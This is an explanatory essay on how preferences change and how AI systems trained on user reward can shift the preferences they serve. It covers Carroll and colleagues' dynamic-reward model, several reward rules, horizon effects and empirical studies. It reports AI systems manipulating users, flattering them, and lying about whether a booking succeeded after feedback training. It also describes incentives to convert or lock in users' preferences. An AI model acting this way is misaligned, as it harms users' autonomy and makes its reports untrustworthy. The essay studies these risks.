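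Ruth Chang found the same pattern in what she calls hard choices. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, recounts her example of someone who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier, but likes the pie more with whipped cream. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would have to be tastier than the sorbet, but the taster may not think it is. Chang concludes that the two desserts are on a par, which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

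Chang argues that ignorance can't explain this, because the person has tried both desserts and is the authority on what tastes good to her. A sceptic might answer that people can be unsure exactly how much they enjoyed something. If Chang is right, no single utility function can represent the person's ranking, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Goodman infers that an objective function can't always represent human decisions. That holds for a single function, but a set of functions can reproduce the pattern, as Aneri's two do.

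Chang also thinks that a person can resolve a hard choice by committing herself to one of the options, which gives her a new reason to choose it. If Aneri committed herself to conservation, that would settle the matter, but it wouldn't show that conservation had been better all along.

When the unanimity rule leaves options unranked, we need another rule for choosing among them. We might allow any option unless an available alternative is better by every admissible function. Suppose Aneri is choosing among A+, B and a job as a ranger with powers of arrest, which is worth 5.5 by her present function and 4.5 by her later one. Neither A+ nor B is better than the ranger's job by both functions, so she may take it. But neither function, nor any weighted average of the two, ranks it best. The philosopher Isaac Levi preferred a stricter rule, which allows an option only if some admissible function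 ranks it best, and so excludes the ranger's job.

### Two exchanges that leave her worse off

Suppose Aneri has accepted A+, and somebody offers her B in exchange. Neither is better by both functions, so she may agree. If somebody then offers her A in exchange for B, she may agree for the same reason. She now has the post she started with, but with a longer commute. A is worse than A+ by both functions, 6 to 7 and 3 to 4.

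Philosophers call this a money-pump argument. *There are no coherence theorems* explains that such arguments are meant to show that someone who violates an axiom of rational preference can end up worse off in some respect and better off in none, even if she knows in advance what offers she will get. Aneri violates the completeness axiom because her ranking is only partial.

One reply is that the rule allows Aneri to make each exchange but doesn't require it. That is true, but she could still lose something for nothing while doing only what the rule allows.

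If she knows both offers are coming, she can compare whole plans instead of single exchanges. Keeping A+ scores higher on both functions than making both exchanges, so she should rule out making both. She may still take B and keep it. If the second offer comes as a surprise, she could follow a policy of never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. She gave up A+, so she would refuse A.

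Gustafsson, who defends the money-pump argument, objects that when Aneri has B and is offered A, she has no reason to rule out A, even if she remembers her earlier choices, because she can no longer get A+. He relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which is roughly that what is rational at any point in a series of choices depends only on what can still happen from there. Suppose another woman, otherwise like Aneri, has had B from the start and receives the same offer. The principle implies that Aneri may accept if the other woman may, but the policy allows only the other woman to accept.

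Aneri can point out that accepting would complete a series of exchanges that leaves her worse off by both of her utility functions, whereas the other woman would only be swapping one job for another. Gustafsson would presumably object that this lets a lost option affect a choice to which it is no longer relevant. People who think, as Pettigrew does, that past commitments and sacrifices can give someone reasons have less cause to accept Gustafsson's principle.

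Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument shows only that Aneri should rank all her options, not how she should rank them. She would avoid the loss whether she gave all the weight to her present utility function or to her later one. In the first case she would refuse to exchange A+ for B, and in the second she would take B and then refuse to exchange it for A.

### What economists use in place of one function

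Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists rank options directly by people's choices. On their criterion, someone unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a customer chooses between fruit and cake by taking whichever is at the front of the counter, but never takes a stale roll when she could have either. Fruit and cake both rank above the roll, but neither ranks above the other. The criterion resembles the unanimity rule, with choice situations in place of utility functions. Bernheim and Rangel proved that the resulting ranking has no cycles.

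The main objection is that people are too inconsistent for the criterion to rank much. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, reports that people given the same two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. Someone who picks her usual favourite 85% of the time is about that inconsistent, and has only about a 20% chance of picking it ten times in a row. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to ignore choices made under conditions that suggest a mistake. But economists then have to assume what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't get that kind of assumption from behaviour.

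Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, considers whether brain measurements could help. Two models of a smoker's decisions might fit all her choices but predict different brain activity. Measuring that activity could show which model is more accurate, and perhaps whether seeing a cigarette temporarily weakens the influence of her long-run preferences. But Zhu argues that no measurement can show whether her long-run preferences are the ones that count for her welfare. Similarly, scans of Aneri before and after police training would record the change in her values but wouldn't show which values to use.

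Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who began publishing on changing tastes in 1971, studied sequences of improvements, in which each move is better by the preferences the person has when she makes it. He calls preferences adaptive if they shift in favour of whatever a person currently has, so that she doesn't want to undo a move once she has made it. (This is broader than Elster's use of the term, which requires her options to be restricted.) He showed that, under certain technical conditions, someone with adaptive preferences can't return to her starting point by a sequence of improvements. An economist can then treat the end of such a sequence as better than its beginning.

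The technical conditions matter. In the circular example with three lives, the person could move from A to C, then to B, then back to A, preferring each new life to the one she left both when she moves and afterwards.

A sequence of improvements can also lead someone to an option she would have refused if offered it directly. Suppose Aneri could move from conservation to a desk job with the police, and from there to police work. While she works in conservation, she ranks the desk job first, conservation second and police work last. At the desk, she comes to rank police work first and conservation last, and she keeps that ranking as an officer. Each move is an improvement when she makes it, so police work counts as better than conservation. An employer who controlled the order of the offers could lead her there deliberately. Von Weizsäcker could reply that she wouldn't want to go back, but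 someone who had taken Bricker's complacency pill wouldn't want to go back either.

Sugden would stop using preferences to rank outcomes. He doubts that people always have considered preferences, meaning coherent ones that remain stable under experience and reflection. He describes an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which people listened to an annoying sound. The researchers asked whether they would hypothetically listen again for a sum based on the first three digits of their social security number, then asked for the lowest payment they would accept. People whose numbers were above the median asked for 60% more than the others, although they knew where the first sum had come from. There may therefore be no true price for listening that they could discover.

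Under Sugden's opportunity criterion, people are better off when they can get more of the things they might turn out to want. One set of options is better than another if it contains everything in the other set and something else. Sugden imagines buying a cold, sweet drink on a hot day, although he normally dislikes sweet drinks and wouldn't have bought this one if the shop had put it on a lower shelf. He still values having been able to buy it.

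Sugden argues that an economist should ask what people actually value, and that many people value being able to satisfy their desires as they arise, without further justification. He is answering a critic who might say that satisfying an arbitrary desire has no value unless the person has a reason for it. He accepts that someone can value this ability and still welcome certain restrictions on her own choices.

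This answer is convincing for drinks, but less so for options that change what people want. Hammond's potential addict would do better by his present preferences if nobody offered him the drug. Sugden answers elsewhere that responsible people regard all their past and future choices as their own, whatever they now want, and so have no need to restrict them. Some people think of themselves this way, but the young Russian nobleman, who tried to stop his older self from keeping the land, didn't.

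Mark Fabian and Malte Dold (2025) look for preferences that economists can rely on. They intend these "agentic" preferences to be steadier than the ones that shift with the position of a drink on a shelf. Agentic preferences might be steady enough for judging small interventions, but police training could change Aneri's. Sugden's criterion avoids that difficulty because it doesn't depend on her preferences at any particular time. It ranks a police contract that lets her return to conservation after a year above an otherwise identical one that doesn't. But it can't rank two contracts if each gives her an option that the other lacks, and it can't determine whether she should join the police.

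## AI systems that can change the preferences they serve

Sugden can avoid judging Aneri's preferences, but a company that trains an AI system has to choose something for the system to maximize, and companies often choose a measure of user satisfaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system can raise such a score either by giving people more of what they want or by changing them so that what they want is easier to supply. One of his examples is a social media recommender system that maximizes clicks. It is easier to find things people will click on if their tastes are predictable, so the system gets more clicks if its recommendations make users more predictable. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system tries different recommendations and repeats those that lead to more clicks over time, which may include some that change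 the user.

When a factory pollutes a river, economists typically measure the harm by how much money the people downstream would accept in compensation. This method doesn't work well when the harm changes people's preferences. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) describes a "manipulation externality", in which one party's actions change how another party forms preferences, and nobody has anticipated, priced, compensated or regulated the change. The compensation people would accept then depends on the preferences that were changed. For example, someone whom a platform has taught to enjoy outrage might ask for no compensation at all.

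### Several reward functions for one person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, turns his warning into a mathematical model. It begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If a company trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, which leaves her content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

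AI researchers usually describe a problem like this with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The new model, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, replaces the single reward function with a family of them:

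- s_t is the state of the world at step t, and a_t is what the AI does at that step.
- θ_t is the person's cognitive state at step t. It includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the reward that someone in cognitive state θ would give to an action and its result.
- P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the AI's action.

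Because the AI's action affects θ_{t+1} as well as s_{t+1}, the AI can change which reward function the person has.

In the main example, an AI can either do nothing or show a man called Bob some conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. He would reward each action as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
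|---|---|---|
| Bob as he originally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Doing nothing for three steps earns 30 under Bob's original reward function and −300 under the one he would have as a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy theories for all three steps earns −300 under the original function and 300 under the conspiracy theorist's. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous, meaning no single policy is best under every reward function he could have.

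An engineer can't avoid this problem by treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and writing one reward function that takes it as an input, because she still has to choose which of his cognitive states to use. Bob hates conspiracy theories before the step that converts him and loves them after it. The reward for that step is −100 if she uses his state of mind before it and 100 if she uses his state of mind after it.

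Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a rule U for scoring complete histories, we can always rewrite the problem with a single fixed reward function. The state includes the whole history, and the reward at the end is that history's score. This is the same device as the function over histories that could represent any rule of conduct, and it is no more helpful in choosing U.

The model's rewards may not be enough to determine whether an AI should change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once a nudge has energized her, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired and won't welcome it. Each of her four rewards is the same as Bob's corresponding reward. Many people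 would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would allow it to nudge Diana, and no rule based only on the rewards can give both results.

### Real-time, final and initial reward

Three simple rules add up the rewards at every step until the horizon H, which is the number of steps the AI takes into account. They differ only in which of the person's reward functions they use:

Real-time reward: Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

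Final reward: Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Initial reward: Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, as G did for the woman who might move abroad. Initial reward uses the person's starting preferences, as F did. Final reward would score all three of the woman's years abroad by the tastes she ended up with there, so moving would score 21 and staying 15.

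Under real-time reward, the AI's first attempt to convert Bob costs 100, because he still has his original preferences. Each later step earns 100.

| Horizon | Doing nothing throughout | Showing conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Doing nothing yields 10H and converting him yields 100H − 200, so converting him yields more from the third step onwards. Recommender systems trained to maximize total engagement over time come close to following this rule, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

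A defender of real-time reward could say that the example is unfair to Bob. If he minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would give the first step a much lower reward than −100. Over ten steps, any reward below −800 would protect him. But Carroll and colleagues point out that he would then be choosing his number to defeat his later self, and the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own number, and neither would have a reason to stop.

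Maximizing real-time reward can also rule out a policy that is best by every reward function the person could have. Suppose a calm user gives quiet music a reward of 5 and loud music 4, an excited user gives them 10 and 9, and only loud music makes people excited. For a user who starts calm, two steps of quiet music earn 5 + 5 = 10 and two steps of loud music earn 4 + 9 = 13, even though quiet music is better by both reward functions. Bykvist's diagonal answer conflicts with Dominance for the same reason, because it also evaluates each life only by the preferences that come with it.

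Final reward gives the AI even more reason to influence people, though it seems attractive because people often understand an experience better afterwards. With a horizon of one step, converting Bob scores 100, because the conspiracy theorist he becomes judges the step that converted him, while doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people read answers and then say which they prefer. They may prefer an answer because it is better, or because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out something they would have objected to.

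Initial reward removes the AI's reason to convert Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he changed his mind, the AI would try to change it back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning his preferences again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because by then the AI would have made sure he gave the same answers.

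Their cooking example, in which a person and a robot make soup together in a video game, illustrates both kinds of influence. The person initially likes delivering finished plates, but she comes to enjoy whichever task she does. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so she would get more frequent rewards if she enjoyed handling onions. A robot that maximizes real-time reward could block the plates until she gives up and learns to like onions. A robot that maximizes initial reward could keep her away from the onions, even when carrying one would help, in case she starts to enjoy it.

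An AI that maximizes initial reward may also have to change the preferences it serves. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, and his AI can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. By his original reward function, drinking one unit is worth −1 and drinking two is worth 0, so the AI makes him want three to get him to drink two. Charlie now drinks what he originally wanted, but his new reward function values his situation at −5, because he is anxious and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a version of Parfit's would-be poet, in which an AI talks him into a life that he then dislikes.

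### Five more rules

Carroll and colleagues compare these three rules with five others. Here, inaction means a policy of always doing nothing.

| Rule | What the AI should do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts reward | Score each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing | It gives no credit for helping people develop in better ways than they would have alone |
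| Constrained real-time reward | Maximize real-time reward, but only with policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have without the AI | It often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Maximize the reward at the present step and ignore the future | The AI is less capable, and some kinds of influence pay immediately |
| Privileged reward | Maximize total reward by one reward function that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and satisfying it may still change the person |
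| ParetoUD | Choose a policy that is at least as good as inaction by every reachable reward function, and that no other such policy improves on | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged reward, based on preferences that nobody may ever come to have.

The "UD" in the last rule stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if

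EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is expected total reward by the reward function of someone in cognitive state θ. Like the unanimity rule for Aneri's jobs, it needs no weights and no common scale. It lets an AI influence people when the influence is an improvement by all their possible reward functions. In Bob's case, every conspiracy theory the AI shows him lowers the total by his original reward function from 10 to −100 for that step, so only inaction qualifies. But Diana's numbers are the same, so the rule also leaves her on the couch.

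ParetoUD is less cautious about Charlie. He could come to want two, three or four units of water, and drinking two is better than drinking one under each of those three reward functions. The rule therefore allows the AI to make him anxious. Carroll and colleagues list this as the rule's recommendation and mark it as hard to assess. They also say that the rule guarantees no harm to any "self", but Charlie's reward, judged by the preferences he has at the time, falls from −1 to −5. The guarantee misses this loss because it holds each reward function fixed and doesn't count the effect of moving from one to another.

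Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on knowing what would happen if the AI did nothing. It is unclear what doing nothing would mean for a recommender system, since the page has to show something. In a clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as inaction, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove the incentive

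The AI benefits from converting Bob only from the third step, so a short enough horizon would remove its reason to convert him, but in other cases a short horizon can encourage influence. Some researchers have recommended short horizons and others longer ones. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects. An AI with a short horizon can't learn any form of influence that takes longer than that to carry out. It also has less time to make up the reward it loses while influencing someone. But a short horizon can exclude the harm that influence does later, which gives the AI more reason to use it.

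Clickbait illustrates the last effect. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon mostly serves ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But in Carroll and colleagues' example, even the best long plan ends with clickbait, because at the last step there is no later trust to lose. A longer horizon might also let the system discover that it can make people addicted, which it couldn't do when looking only one step ahead.

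Theorem 1 in their paper gives a condition under which real-time reward will favour influence if the horizon is long enough. It covers cases with a finite number of states, two reward functions and no randomness, in which the person keeps her original preferences until the AI takes a particular action and can never return to them afterwards. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. If

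r̄(after influence) − r̄(best policy without influence) > ε

for some positive ε, then beyond some horizon every optimal policy influences her. The reason is that the cost of bringing about the change is paid once, while the gain continues. If the change costs 500 and then raises her average reward from 5 to 5.1, it pays for itself after about 5,000 steps. Bob's case doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because he recovers whenever the AI does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.

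When the benefits of influence fade, lengthening the horizon can first create the incentive and then remove it. In one of the appendix's examples, an AI earns 1 per step if it leaves a person alone. If it influences her, it loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 in the third, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that.

| Horizon | Leaving her alone | Influencing her |
|---|---|---|
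| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

In one case, influence is worthwhile only at horizons from 6 to 15. Carroll and colleagues even construct a case in which it is worthwhile only at odd horizons. They don't expect to see that in practice, but to choose a safe horizon, a designer has to know how each kind of influence affects reward over time, and a real system may be capable of many kinds.

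### Uncertainty about preferences

Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts, and to let people correct it or switch it off. This helps when the machine might be wrong about a fixed preference, but the AI in Bob's example already knows both of his reward functions exactly.

We could also treat the AI as uncertain about which function counts. If it has confidence p in Bob's original function, then over three steps doing nothing is worth 30p − 300(1 − p) and showing him conspiracy theories is worth −300p + 300(1 − p). The AI should do nothing if p is above about 65%. As with Aneri's two functions, though, p is only a weight unless one of the functions is correct.

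The AI's evidence also depends on when it asks. Bob will reject conspiracy theories if the AI asks him today and defend them if it converts him first. A well-designed AI would treat his answer after conversion as poor evidence of what he wanted all along. But to do this, it needs an account of which changes make a person's answers less trustworthy, and uncertainty alone doesn't provide one.

### Norms in place of preferences

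In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. They propose that developers align each AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would personally like to receive.

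A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, which doesn't assume that it knows a person's preferences or that what she wants in one situation carries over to another. When she faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps her understand her options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change through reflection, exploration or even drift, but it doesn't manipulate them. It also considers other people's interests, so it may refuse to help her harm someone.

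This approach can treat Bob and Diana differently, although their numbers are the same. Nudging Diana is part of a personal trainer's job, because people hire trainers to push them when they would rather stay on the couch, but nobody gives an assistant the job of converting them to conspiracy theories. Bob's later enthusiasm also wouldn't excuse the assistant, since the standard for its conduct doesn't come from him.

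The approach has more trouble with Alice. Under one conception, a good assistant holds her to her earlier request, and under another it orders the fast food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant should allow value change through "normatively acceptable" means, but this requires an account of legitimate change, which they take from Ammann. People's ideas of good assistance may also change as they get used to their assistants. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could also represent the changing preferences of a whole society, so the problem could return when people renegotiate the norms.

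An AI that tries to maximize its total reward across all the instructions it will ever receive has a reason to persuade users to give it instructions that are easier to carry out. This is Russell's problem with instructions in place of preferences. Building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving the AI incomplete preferences, so that it ranks two histories only if the user gave the same instructions at the same times in both. The AI could then try to do well at whatever the user asked without preferring that she ask for one thing rather than another.

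We could extend this idea by having an AI rank one history against another only if Bob's preferences develop the same way in both. The AI would have no reason to convert him, but also no reason to avoid converting him by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should decide how the systems may do this. They criticise ParetoUD as likely to recommend inaction in most real situations. Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences and divides the preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to general values. It also separates what the AI does from how designers let it present information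 and ask questions.

The AI should try to increase the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while obeying five constraints:

1. It must not cause too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
2. At the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
3. It must not move her preferences too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
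4. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second constraint, which Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, looks like final reward. It requires that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, D is how dissatisfied she would then be with τ, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. If the AI converts Bob, he ends up delighted, so D is 0. If it leaves him alone, he is also content, and D is again 0. The constraint therefore permits both policies. This is an improvement on final reward, which over three steps favours converting him by 300 to 30, but it doesn't protect him. If the AI estimates well-being from his clicks and comments as he makes them, converting him will look better, and reflective endorsement gives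 no reason to object.

The constraint can give the AI a new reason to influence people. Suppose one plan would raise a user's estimated well-being by 80 but she would regret it, and another would raise it by 50 and she would endorse it. The constraint rules out the first plan. But if the AI could persuade her not to regret it, and doing so subtracted only 5, the first plan would pass with a score of 75. So the main objection to final reward also applies to reflective endorsement whenever it would otherwise block a higher-scoring plan.

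Kanwal and Tran can answer that the other constraints would prevent this. The constraint on accuracy of belief protects Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, whatever he comes to think of them. But they restrict it to factual errors, so it wouldn't stop an AI from giving him a taste for gossip or gambling without telling him anything untrue.

The remaining option is to limit the AI's influence. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline, and cap both the distance at each step and the total. Suppose we score Bob's preferences as 0 when he is himself and 1 when he is a conspiracy theorist. After three steps as a conspiracy theorist, his total is 3, so capping the total at 2 would protect him. The same cap would stop the trainer from helping Diana.

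The details need more work. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap at each step as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits how far the person is from the baseline at that step. A cap of 0.5 would allow a sudden jump to 0.4 but not a drift to 0.6 over several years. Using expected preferences is also risky because opposite changes cancel out. If an AI is equally likely to push someone to 1 or to −1, her expected preference is still 0, and the measure records no influence.

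Most importantly, someone has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They recognise that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence, and that the model does not determine the right answer until designers decide which changes count as improvements. Their five constraints make those decisions easier to see, and separating beliefs from preferences is an advance on using a single cognitive state. But under the constraint that requires consulting the person, she is still consulted after the AI has had a chance to change her.

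### Evidence of influence on users

Russell's argument requires that systems can change people and that training rewards them for doing so. Most studies test only one of these claims.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the claim about training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They trained small language models to get good ratings from users simulated by another language model, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking help. The models learned to encourage harmful behaviour and to lie about whether a booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to such tactics, a model could learn to identify these users and behave normally with everyone else. This is good evidence that training on feedback can produce manipulation, but it doesn't show how real people would change, because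 the researchers decided in advance how the simulated users would respond.

A milder version occurred in a deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI didn't report whether the update changed anyone's attitudes.

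*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict of their own, those who got flattering responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained on those ratings would therefore reward the responses that had changed people. But the responses may have changed only participants' beliefs about who was at fault, and not what they wanted from their relationships.

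The largest persuasion experiments are also evidence that AI persuasion works mainly by changing beliefs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about political issues, and measured how far they agreed with a statement on each issue. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. If people changed their minds about a policy because of claims about its results, this was derived preference change, and correcting the false claims might reverse some of it.

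Gauthier and colleagues came closer to Russell's example in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of the social network X to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and made their opinions more conservative, including their views on which policy issues mattered most. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable opposite effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The experiment didn't detect a change in which party people identified with, and it doesn't show that the shift in opinions caused the increase in engagement.

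Kanwal and Tran cite an earlier Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, in which changing what appeared in users' feeds altered the emotions they expressed. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a change of mood or belief can count as a change of reward function, because θ includes everything that affects a person's evaluations. By that definition, all the human experiments provide evidence of influence, but none establishes a fundamental preference change, because none tested whether people would still have disagreed after getting the same information.

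Researchers could test whether an AI system has changed its users' preferences by comparing people who used it with people who did not. At the end of the study, they would correct any false claims and ask both groups to rank the same fully described outcomes. If the groups' rankings still differed months later, false beliefs or a passing mood would be a less likely explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out other differences in belief that the descriptions had not removed.
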